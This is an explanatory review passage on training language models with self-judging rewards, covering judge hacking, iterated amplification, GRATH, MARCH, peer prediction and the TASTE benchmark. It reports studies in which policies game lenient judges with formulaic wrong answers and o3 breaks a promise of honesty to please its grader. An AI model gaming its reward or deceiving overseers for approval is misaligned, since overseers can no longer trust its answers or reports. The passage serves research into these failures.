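Accuracy never rose in Zhou's main experiment, but it can rise a long way before it falls. Rentschler and Roberts's self-graded model passed 90% on GSM8K, but when they kept training it well beyond that point, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept climbing. The solutions had become formulaic and had little to do with the problem, but the judge still marked them correct. The researchers suspect the policy was exploiting the judge's tendency to agree.

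Stopping training before performance collapses keeps the gains. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), models trained to match their own majority answer roughly doubled the starting model's score at their best, but longer training could make performance collapse. A small validation set with known answers reliably identified the best point to stop. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that rewards for majority answers and for the model's own certainty both failed under long training for all the models tested except one specialised in math. Even that model collapsed after about 200 steps when trained on its own certainty. Early stopping helps only if accuracy rises first, which it did not in Zhou's experiment.

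A few known answers can also prevent the collapse during training. When Rentschler and Roberts added the correct answer to the judge's prompt for 10% of the training questions, accuracy stayed stable through extended training. With 1%, it was only slightly lower. For the 7,473 training problems in GSM8K, 1% would be about 75 known answers.

The policy's prompt doesn't show which questions have a known answer, so a solution that only sounds right will sometimes fail. The reward was the logarithm of P(True), which may explain why so few labels were enough. A P(True) of 0.95 gives a reward of −0.05, while 0.001 gives −6.9, so one firm rejection can outweigh many acceptances.

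*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) studied which questions are worth labelling when a model trains on its own majority answers. A strategy that tended to pick questions whose majority answer was wrong substantially reduced collapse. A developer without labels would have to guess which majority answers are wrong.

### Frozen judges and panels of judges

A policy can also learn the weaknesses of a frozen judge. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, using 12 combinations of a policy and a frozen judge that saw no answer key. The judge's acceptance rate rose in all 11 combinations where Wang recorded it, but no combination raised average accuracy on new problems by more than four points. The table shows results for the 0.5-billion-parameter policy after 150 training steps.

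| Frozen judge | Answers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |

Gold labels didn't detectably improve this policy either, so we can learn little about the judges from its flat results, though we can learn from its large drops. A policy with 1.5 billion parameters gained about five points with gold labels but showed no clear gain with any judge. The mistakes the judges accepted resembled Zhou's. One solution was correct until the last step, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

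Wang trained without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, which probably made the grades easier to exploit. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, removing that penalty changed 22–94% of the trained models' answers to new questions, and accuracy fell by half in two runs with a lenient judge.

Rentschler and Roberts got better results with frozen judges, though accuracy peaked and then declined with two of them. In *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), a frozen critic scored solutions to math problems. In the runs that stayed stable, its ability to rank correct solutions above incorrect ones remained about the same throughout 310 training steps. Freezing a judge can therefore work, but it does not help if the judge was already easy to fool.

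Training with a panel of judges has worked poorly. When Zhou trained a policy to produce answers that Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges would all accept, the share of its wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by a larger Qwen judge outside the panel rose from 56% to 85%. Rentschler and Roberts averaged the verdicts of four judges, which made the reward smoother, but accuracy still collapsed. A panel catches only the errors that at least one member detects, and these judges shared many weaknesses.

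### Whether stronger judges are enough

Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) were more optimistic in *Self Rewarding Self Improving*. Their method, RLSR, uses a frozen model to judge answers without an answer key. They first tested it on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 2, 3, 5 and 7 can reach 19 with 7 × 3 − 2.

Researchers used Qwen2.5-7B as both policy and judge, and tried four judging prompts. With three of them, the policy learned to exploit the judge. With the most explicit prompt, the policy improved by about 20%, as much as one trained with a program that checked every solution. The researchers had refined that prompt to reduce false acceptances, so they needed to know which answers were correct.

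Qwen2.5-7B then trained on about 9,000 practice integrals that it had generated itself. Its score on the qualifying exam for the MIT Integration Bee, a calculus competition, rose by 8 points to 43%, just above GPT-4o's 42%. On a simpler set of integrals, the model being trained improved even though the judge wrongly accepted about 10% of answers and wrongly rejected about 10%.

With GPT-4o as the judge, the score of a version of Qwen that was already better at these integrals rose from 50% to 67%. GPT-4o was less sensitive to prompt wording than the small judges and harder to exploit. Simonds and colleagues infer that stronger judges will need less careful prompting, but they leave open whether models will improve at exploiting judges faster than judges improve at detecting it.

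Zhou's 14-billion-parameter judge accepted 77% of the trained policy's wrong answers, which seems to contradict this hope, but the two studies used quite different tasks. Checking a Countdown solution takes a line of arithmetic, and a proposed integral can be checked by differentiating it, while checking a word problem largely means solving it again. Zhou's policy also gave wrong answers about 80% of the time, so there were many mistakes that training could reinforce.

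Neither study tested the most relevant case, long training against a very strong judge on questions that are hard to check. Zhou tested no judge larger than 14 billion parameters. Simonds and colleagues stopped the GPT-4o run because of its cost while the score was still rising, so the score might have collapsed with more training. GPT-4o was also grading a different model, whereas the judge in Greenblatt's scheme is a copy of the policy. A stronger judge there normally means a stronger policy, which may be better at exploiting the judge.

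Wang's results support a more limited version of the claim. Within each of three model families, larger judges were harder to fool, and judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training tended to remain more reliable during it. But size did not predict reliability well across families, and even Qwen2.5 7B accepted about half of the wrong answers late in training.

Letting the judge reason before grading may help more than increasing its size alone. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compared judges on tasks without checkable answers. Policies trained with non-reasoning judges exploited them severely, while policies trained with reasoning judges kept improving when graded by a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b. Wang notes that some of these gains came from adversarial outputs, so the stronger model's scores probably overstate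 the improvement.

For factual questions answered from memory, I expect a stronger judge to help mainly by knowing more, since calculation often can't expose a false claim.

### Correct answers that a strict judge rejects

A judge that rejects correct answers can also do lasting damage, especially when the model being trained may answer "I don't know". In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Llama-3.1-8B could name the capitals of 187 former states, such as the Roman Empire and Yugoslavia. After training with a strict Qwen judge, it answered "I don't know" for 98% of these states, though it still named the capitals of present-day countries.

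Only 12 of the 750 training questions had produced correct answers about former states, and the judge had rejected 11 of those. For example, it rejected "Rome" because its P(True) was 0.96 and the cutoff was above 0.98. To confirm the cause, the researchers used a more lenient grader and changed only the verdicts on these 12 answers. Llama refused 5% of the questions about former capitals when all 12 answers passed and 90% when all 12 failed.

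The model could still name the capitals. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it correctly answered 94% of the questions it had refused. Overall accuracy and refusal rates did not reveal the problem, because a model trained with equally strict random rejections refused about as many questions, with the refusals spread more evenly. Grading by a majority vote of five judges caused nearly the same loss.

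False acceptances affected other questions much less in this study than in Zhou's. Models mostly memorised a wrongly rewarded answer for that one question, while Zhou's policies became more convincing on new problems. This may be because a way of presenting a worked solution carries over more easily than a single wrong fact.

The researchers got better results without a judge. Before training, they sampled 32 answers to each question. They then rewarded the majority answer if at least 20 samples agreed, and "I don't know" otherwise. On average, this method scored within 0.2 points out of 100 of training with an answer key, and none of the 18 runs collapsed. One of the six combinations of model and dataset needed a stricter cutoff because the model was overconfident, and finding that cutoff requires some labelled data.

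### Learning to please the grader

The model might also learn to optimize for the grader's approval rather than for truth. This is hard to detect because both goals lead to the same answers whenever the grader is right.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two motives by changing what a model believed about its grader. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The method has three steps:

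1. Generate thousands of documents, such as news articles and memos, describing a world in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. Generate a second set with the preferences reversed.
2. Fine-tune one copy of the model on each set.
3. Give both copies the same task and compare their behaviour.

In one task, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could finish the work only by breaking that promise. The late version of o3 broke it 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded completion, and 9% when they described one that rewarded honesty. An earlier version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, so the effect of the grader's described preference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

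The researchers found a similar trend with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users or OpenAI's leadership. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, the model's preference changed comparatively little. The strength of the trend varied between tests.

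Learning to exploit a grader may strengthen a model's tendency to follow the grader's supposed preference. In a separate experiment with gpt-oss-120b, a version trained to cheat on tests shifted its behaviour toward that preference by 86 points on average, compared with 33 for the original model.

Højmark and colleagues tested coding and honesty tasks, and o3 had not been trained on its own truthfulness grades. If self-grading produced the same tendency, the policy would give the goldfish myth whenever it predicted that the judge would mark it true, even if the policy could have given the correct answer.

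## Strengthening the judge with iterated amplification

A judge that is only a copy of the policy has no advantage over it. A developer can strengthen the judge by using more computation for the verdict than the policy used for the answer, for example by having several copies of the model each work on a part of the problem. If the developer then trains a single copy to reach the same verdict directly, the next round starts with a better judge. This cycle is called iterated amplification. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed it three years before Greenblatt's post, as a way to train AI systems on tasks too large for a person to demonstrate or check, such as making economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network.

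### Splitting a question among copies

The method starts with a human expert, H, and an untrained model, X. The amplified system, written Amplify^H(X), consists of the human and several copies of the model working together. Four processes run in parallel:

1. H receives a question and asks X a series of subquestions that would help to answer it. H then combines the replies into a final answer, and a program records each decision H made.
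2. A second model, H′, learns from these records to imitate H's subquestions and final answers.
3. H′ takes over H's role and, with copies of X, answers many more questions.
4. X trains on those questions and answers, so that it learns to give the final answer in one step.

At first X answers at random, so it can learn only what H knows unaided. Once X can answer simple questions, H can use those answers to work out slightly harder ones, which X then learns too. The amplified system stays a little ahead of X. If H asks three subquestions each time, ten levels of splitting would produce 3¹⁰ = 59,049 small questions, but the trained X answers the original question directly.

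The method assumes that a person coordinating several copies of X does better than one copy alone. The advantage can be small, since even a 10% improvement gives X something to learn. Christiano and colleagues give the example of comparing two designs for a public transit system. Copies of X could estimate construction costs, forecast how many people will travel and look for risks, while the person decides how much each of these matters.

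Their experiments were much simpler. In one of five toy tasks, X was given a rule that moves each of 64 items to a new position and had to find where an item ends up after applying the rule many times. To get the result of 20 applications, H asked for the result of 10, then asked where 10 more would take the item from there. Another task was to find the distance between two points in a network. A short program acted as H and split the questions in a fixed way.

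X, the model trained by amplification, learned all five tasks almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers, though it needed about twice as much computation per question. Training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples, while amplification took 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the program that split questions, because how to split questions is much easier to learn than the answers.

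These experiments show that training can be stable even when its targets come largely from the model itself. The paper acknowledges that they don't show whether people can split real questions into useful parts. The toy tasks also had two protections against error. The program always received correct answers to basic questions, such as where one item goes in a single step, and it returned a question mark instead of a guess when X's replies were inconsistent or inconclusive. A judge that works from memory lacks the first protection, because it has no basic questions with guaranteed answers.

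### From a human overseer to a self-judge

Each part of the method has a counterpart in self-grading:

| Iterated amplification | Self-judging |
|---|---|
| Question | "Is this answer true?" |
| Model X | The judge |
| Human H, who splits questions and combines replies | The model itself, or a fixed prompt or program |
| Copies of X that answer subquestions | Copies of the judge that check single claims |
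| Basic questions with guaranteed answers | Facts looked up in a trusted source, if there is one |
| Training X on the combined answer | Training the judge to give the combined verdict in one step |

Suppose the policy generates the claim that the Eiffel Tower is older than the Brooklyn Bridge, and the judge gives this a P(True) of 0.6. An amplified judge could query two copies of itself for the opening years, get 1889 for the tower and 1883 for the bridge, and mark the claim false. Training the judge to give this claim a low grade without querying the copies would complete one round. A better judge can then train a better policy, and a copy of that policy can serve as the judge in the next round.

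Splitting a claim into parts helps only if the parts are much easier to judge than the whole. If a verdict depends on k parts, and the judge gets each one wrong independently with probability e, the chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − e)^k. With three parts and a 5% error rate, this is about 14%. Splitting would therefore improve a judge that gets 40% of such claims wrong when it grades them directly, but could harm one that gets only 10% wrong.

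The main difference between the two schemes is that iterated amplification keeps a human involved throughout training. H′ stands in for H most of the time but keeps learning from H's decisions. Christiano and colleagues say the human must be involved because a good answer is defined only implicitly, by how the human combines the replies. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) also defines amplification as a human answering a question with access to a model, though it notes that the human need not take part every time.

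In self-judging, the model chooses the subquestions, answers them and combines the replies, so the only standard is its own idea of truth. If that idea is closer to "what most people would say" than to what is true, each cycle trains the judge to apply the wrong standard more reliably. People still have some influence through writing the prompt and choosing the questions, but nobody corrects the verdicts.

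Splitting might still expose some misconceptions. A judge that labels the goldfish myth as true could generate subquestions about whether anyone has trained goldfish to respond to a signal, and how long the fish remembered it. If the pretraining text described such experiments, the answers would contradict the myth. But the judge would have to generate these subquestions and then give the answers more weight than the familiar claim.

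### When repeated voting helps

The simplest way to amplify a judge is to show the same answer to five copies and take the majority verdict. If each copy errs 30% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is wrong when at least three copies err:

10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.16

The developer then trains one judge to match the majority, a step called distillation. If that judge errs 16% of the time and five samples from it again make independent errors, the next majority errs only about 3% of the time. But if all five samples make the same errors, the error rate stays at the original 30% however often the developer repeats the cycle.

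An average error rate can also hide questions that the judge usually gets wrong, and voting raises the error rate on those questions. For example, if 80% of the questions are ordinary and have a 20% error rate, while the rest involve misconceptions and have a 70% error rate, the average is still 30%. The table assumes that distillation is perfect and that, except in the last row, the five copies err independently on each question.

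| Errors | Start | One round | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% on every question | 30% | 16% | 3% | 0.04% |
| Ordinary questions | 20% | 6% | 0.2% | under 0.01% |
| Misconceptions | 70% | 84% | 97% | 99.96% |
| Ordinary questions and misconceptions together | 30% | 21% | 19% | 20% |
| Identical errors in all five copies | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

In the mixed case, overall accuracy improves, but the judge becomes almost certain to accept the misconceptions. These errors also become harder to catch. Before training, five copies of the judge often disagree about a misconception, which could alert a developer, but after two rounds they are nearly unanimous. Bootstrapped labels carry the same risk when each round's verdicts become the next round's examples.

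Real judges' errors are strongly correlated. Ding's samples often agreed on a wrong answer, and so did Zhou's judges from three model families. To do better than a vote among copies, a developer has to change what the copies see or how they approach the question. Greenblatt ended the 2021 post with three ways to do this, and described the first two as weak forms of amplification.

### Matching a well-prompted model

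Greenblatt's first extension uses a harmful prompt and a helpful prompt, like those in the TruthfulQA experiment. The developer puts the same new question after each prompt and trains the model to answer under the harmful prompt as it does under the helpful one. To do this, the developer can train the model to copy the helpful answer token by token, or use the differences between the two answers to improve a judge.

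The amplified system here is the same model with a better prompt, so the model can't become more truthful than it already is under that prompt. For the GPT-3 model that Lin and colleagues tested, matching the prompted model would have been a modest goal, because the helpful prompt seemed mostly to replace false answers with uninformative ones. A second round would help only if the first had also improved the model's answers under the helpful prompt.

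Chen, Song and Li (2024), in *GRATH*, tested a related method. Instead of using two prompts, they asked the model to write one correct and one incorrect answer to each question. It works as follows:

1. Take questions from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and discard the answer key.
2. Show the model six worked examples, then have it write a plausible correct answer and a plausible incorrect answer to each question. This produced 1,092 usable pairs.
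3. Train the model with DPO to prefer the answers it wrote as correct.
4. Have the trained model write new correct answers, keep the old incorrect ones, and run DPO again.

The method relies on the model giving a truer answer when asked for a correct one than when asked for an incorrect one. It has no judge to check either answer.

The table gives scores on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice tests and on MMLU. MC1 is the percentage of questions on which the model gives the single correct option the highest probability. MC2 is the percentage of probability that the model gives to all the correct options together, averaged over questions.

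| Model | Training | MC1 | MC2 | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat-7B | None | 30.2 | 45.3 | 48.1 |
| Llama-2-Chat-7B | DPO with the ARC answer key | 36.7 | 52.1 | 44.0 |
| Llama-2-Chat-7B | GRATH | 54.7 | 69.1 | 46.9 |
| Zephyr-7B | None | 42.2 | 57.8 | 60.7 |
| Zephyr-7B | GRATH | 53.9 | 66.7 | 51.4 |

GRATH raised Llama's MC1 score by 24 points, above the scores of the 70-billion-parameter models in the comparison. The paper concludes that the method preserves other abilities, but Zephyr's MMLU score fell by nine points.

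Surprisingly, a model trained on its own answers did much better than one trained on the correct ones. With Zephyr, training on the answer key even lowered the TruthfulQA scores. Chen, Song and Li attribute the difference to the similarity between the training answers and the test. Their six examples came from a primer that accompanies TruthfulQA, so the model wrote its science answers in a similar form. Training worked less well when they took the examples from another dataset or showed the model the ARC answers. They also found that training worked better when the correct and incorrect answers were further apart in the model's internal representation.

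Both findings suggest that the model may have learned what TruthfulQA's correct options look like as well as which claims are true. Namjoo and colleagues could pick out most of the true answers from style alone, so a model could raise its multiple-choice score the same way. Grading the model's own written answers for truth and informativeness would be a better test.

MC1 usually peaked after three or four runs of DPO, and further runs sometimes made the MC2 score impossible to compute. The researchers suspect that the model had overfitted and was giving almost no probability to fluent text.

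### Giving the judge something to read

In the second extension, the judge reads passages from a corpus such as Wikipedia before grading the answer. A search selects passages that are likely to be relevant to the question. The developer can then train the judge to give the same verdict without the passages, which would be another round of distillation. Greenblatt suggested that the model could also learn to find better passages through self-supervision.

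Passages can correct an error that every copy of the model shares, which voting cannot do. They also partly restore the guaranteed answers of the toy experiments, as far as the corpus is reliable. Distilling the result is riskier, because a judge trained to reproduce verdicts that depended on unfamiliar facts might learn to give confident verdicts without the knowledge to support them, much as the policy in *FLAME* seemed to learn to make claims beyond its knowledge. A developer can avoid this by letting the judge keep access to the passages.

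Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MARCH*, combined passages with the splitting of questions. One model, Llama-3.1-8B, plays three roles:

1. The solver answers a question using retrieved documents.
2. The proposer turns the solver's response into separate questions, each with the answer that the response gave.
3. The checker answers those questions from the documents without seeing the response. It does so several times, and the majority answer counts.

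The reward is 0 if every answer from the checker matches the solver's and −1 if any differs. Reinforcement learning with this reward trains the model as both solver and checker. Training needs questions and documents but no answer key. According to the paper, the method substantially reduced false statements and made the model competitive with leading closed models on several tests.

Hiding the response from the checker prevents the anchoring that Zhou observed in judges who see a proposed answer, and Li and colleagues hide it for the same reason. But the solver and the checker have the same weights and read the same documents, so they can misread a sentence in the same way and still earn the full reward. A response with no checkable claims would also pass automatically under the formula, so this reward, too, could encourage the model to say less. The implementation concentrates on numbers,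 where the model can easily avoid a mismatch by being vague.

A corpus can also be used with less compute, by counting words. In *Beyond Math and Code*, Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026) argue that a policy and a judge trained on similar text may have the same gaps in their knowledge, so they replaced the judge's sentence-by-sentence grades with statistics from Wikipedia. For each sentence, a small model picks out the subject and object, and an index counts how often their words occur near each other. The sentence scores −0.2 if they never do, −0.1 for one to four times, 0 for five to 19, and +0.1 for 20 or more.

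The counts do help predict whether a sentence is true. In a manual check of 700 sentences, 24% of those with a count of zero were correct, compared with 81% of those with a count of at least 20. Training with this reward improved all six models tested on all five factual benchmarks, with an average gain of 9.6 points on TruthfulQA. It was also more than five times as fast as the training methods it was compared with. However, the reward also depended on whether each final answer matched an answer key, so these gains don't show how well the corpus would work without labels.

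The count doesn't measure the relation between the two terms, which is a serious weakness for misconceptions. "Sydney" and "Australia" must appear together on Wikipedia far more than 20 times, so a sentence naming Sydney as the capital would presumably earn the highest reward. Articles that debunk a well-known myth also add to the count because they contain the same words, whereas a judge that reads the passage can take the word "not" into account.

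### Searching for contradictions

For the third extension, Greenblatt suggested a second model that generates questions and trains as an adversary to the consistency of the other components. The post gives no reward for this model, but the judge's grades for a claim and its negation would provide one:

reward = | P(True | claim) + P(True | negation) − 1 |

If the judge gives 0.8 to "goldfish forget everything within seconds" and 0.5 to its negation, the question writer receives a reward of 0.3. Training would lead the question writer to produce more such questions, and the developer could train the judge to resolve the contradictions. The question writer would also help supply questions, the only outside input the original scheme needs.

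An adversarial question writer can find weak points that a fixed set of questions misses, but this reward measures inconsistency rather than error. A judge that gives the goldfish myth 0.9 and its negation 0.1 is perfectly consistent, so the question writer gets no reward for finding its mistake. The question writer could also hack the reward by asking vague or badly formed questions, on which almost any judge is inconsistent. Even when it finds a real contradiction, the reward doesn't show which verdict is wrong. Resolving the conflict in favour of the more confident verdict could strengthen a misconception.

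### Rewarding answers that predict other answers

Peer prediction also uses several models, but its scores do not depend on any model's opinion of whether an answer is true. Economists developed it to get people to report honestly when nobody can check their reports. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, ICLR 2026) applied it to language models.

Several participants answer the same question. A separate model, the expert, then estimates how likely one participant's answer (the target) is, both before and after seeing another participant's answer (the source). The source earns

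score = log p(target | source) − log p(target)

and its total is the sum over all targets and experts. Suppose the expert gives the target answer a probability of 0.2 beforehand. If seeing the source raises this to 0.5, the source earns log 2.5 ≈ 0.92. If it lowers the probability to 0.1, the source earns log 0.5 ≈ −0.69. The expert never has to decide who is right, so it can be much weaker than the models it scores.

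The score resembles the mutual predictability that ICM maximises, but it subtracts how predictable the target already was. This reduces the reward for uninformative agreement. If the expert already predicts that every participant will answer "true", one more "true" barely changes its estimate, and the source receives almost no reward.

In the main experiment, the researchers damaged an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by fine-tuning it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then scored answers from four copies of Llama, one of which was instructed to deceive, and used DPO to train the damaged model toward high-scoring answers and away from low-scoring ones. The expert was SmolLM-135M, which has 135 million parameters and received no extra fine-tuning. The training restored most of the lost accuracy on questions from 85 subject areas. It worked better than training on the verdicts of an ordinary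 prompted judge, even one with 7 billion parameters.

A second set of tests measured how well the scores separated honest participants from deceptive ones. Surprisingly, the separation improved as the participants became larger relative to the expert, and the scores still distinguished the two groups when the participants were more than 100 times the expert's size. Ordinary judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size.

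These results are encouraging for overseeing stronger models, but the experiment restored truthfulness that the model had recently lost. The same training had little effect on the accuracy of an ordinary Llama model. Also, only one of the four participants was trying to deceive, so deceptive answers were in the minority. If the participants shared a misconception, most of their answers would be false.

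Suppose three participants repeat the myth that goldfish remember for only a few seconds, and one correctly answers that they remember for months. The expert starts at 50% for each answer and moves to 80% for whichever one it sees. If the score counts all four targets, including the source's own answer, as the published algorithm does, each myth answer scores 3 log 1.6 + log 0.4 ≈ 0.49. The correct answer scores log 1.6 + 3 log 0.4 ≈ −2.28, so training on this pair would teach the myth.

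Qiu, Carroll and Allen's partial reply is that a well-informed source can help the expert predict less informed answers, because someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong. An answer saying that goldfish remember things for months might therefore score well, but only if it also mentions that many people believe they remember for seconds, and the expert uses that hint.

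The paper also proves that honest answering is an equilibrium, meaning that no participant expects to gain by being the only one to change its strategy. The basic proof assumes that all participants have the same prior beliefs about how the answers are related, and a second proof relaxes this assumption for large and varied groups. In both, "honest" means reporting one's own belief, so repeating the myth counts as honest if the participant believes it. The proofs also don't cover participants that deceive together, which is a particular concern when they are all copies of one model.

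### Judging what nobody can look up

The case for amplification is strongest on questions with no answer key and no passage to consult. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests models on one such task, judging proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals. In each, a researcher who reported strong confidence scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale.

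The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researcher's preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Other leading models scored as low as about 41%. Human experts scored an estimated 77%. With so few pairs, each model score has a margin of error of about ten points, so the ranking of the models is unreliable.

Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, even though both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

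Some of the errors on TASTE are systematic, which limits how much a majority vote could improve accuracy. If five judges were each right 60% of the time with independent errors, their majority would be right about 68% of the time. But Baig and colleagues found that models put too much weight on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although the instructions warned against this. Removing that question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs it affected. Changing the order of two proposals also moved the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points. A developer can average out the effect of order by asking once in each order, but five copies that overvalue the same feature will mostly make the same errors, so a vote will correct few of them.

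Adding few-shot examples of researchers' past preferences to the prompt helped some models but not others. The models' written justifications often relied on shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher tended to like. Only Fable 5 improved consistently with more thinking, from 48% accuracy at low effort to 60% at maximum effort.

The human judges were not very reliable either. Before discussion, they agreed with other researchers' preferences only 53% of the time. After discussion, agreement was 68% for judgements made with strong confidence, but no higher than before across all judgements. The labels therefore record filtered expert preferences, and a model could disagree with them and still be right about which project would succeed.

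Neither the people nor the models in *TASTE* had much help, and one reader in the forum discussion doubted that either had enough resources to form a considered opinion. An amplified judge could use separate copies of the model to search for earlier work, estimate costs and look for flaws in the method. Somebody would still have to decide how much weight to give each result, which Christiano and colleagues left to the human.
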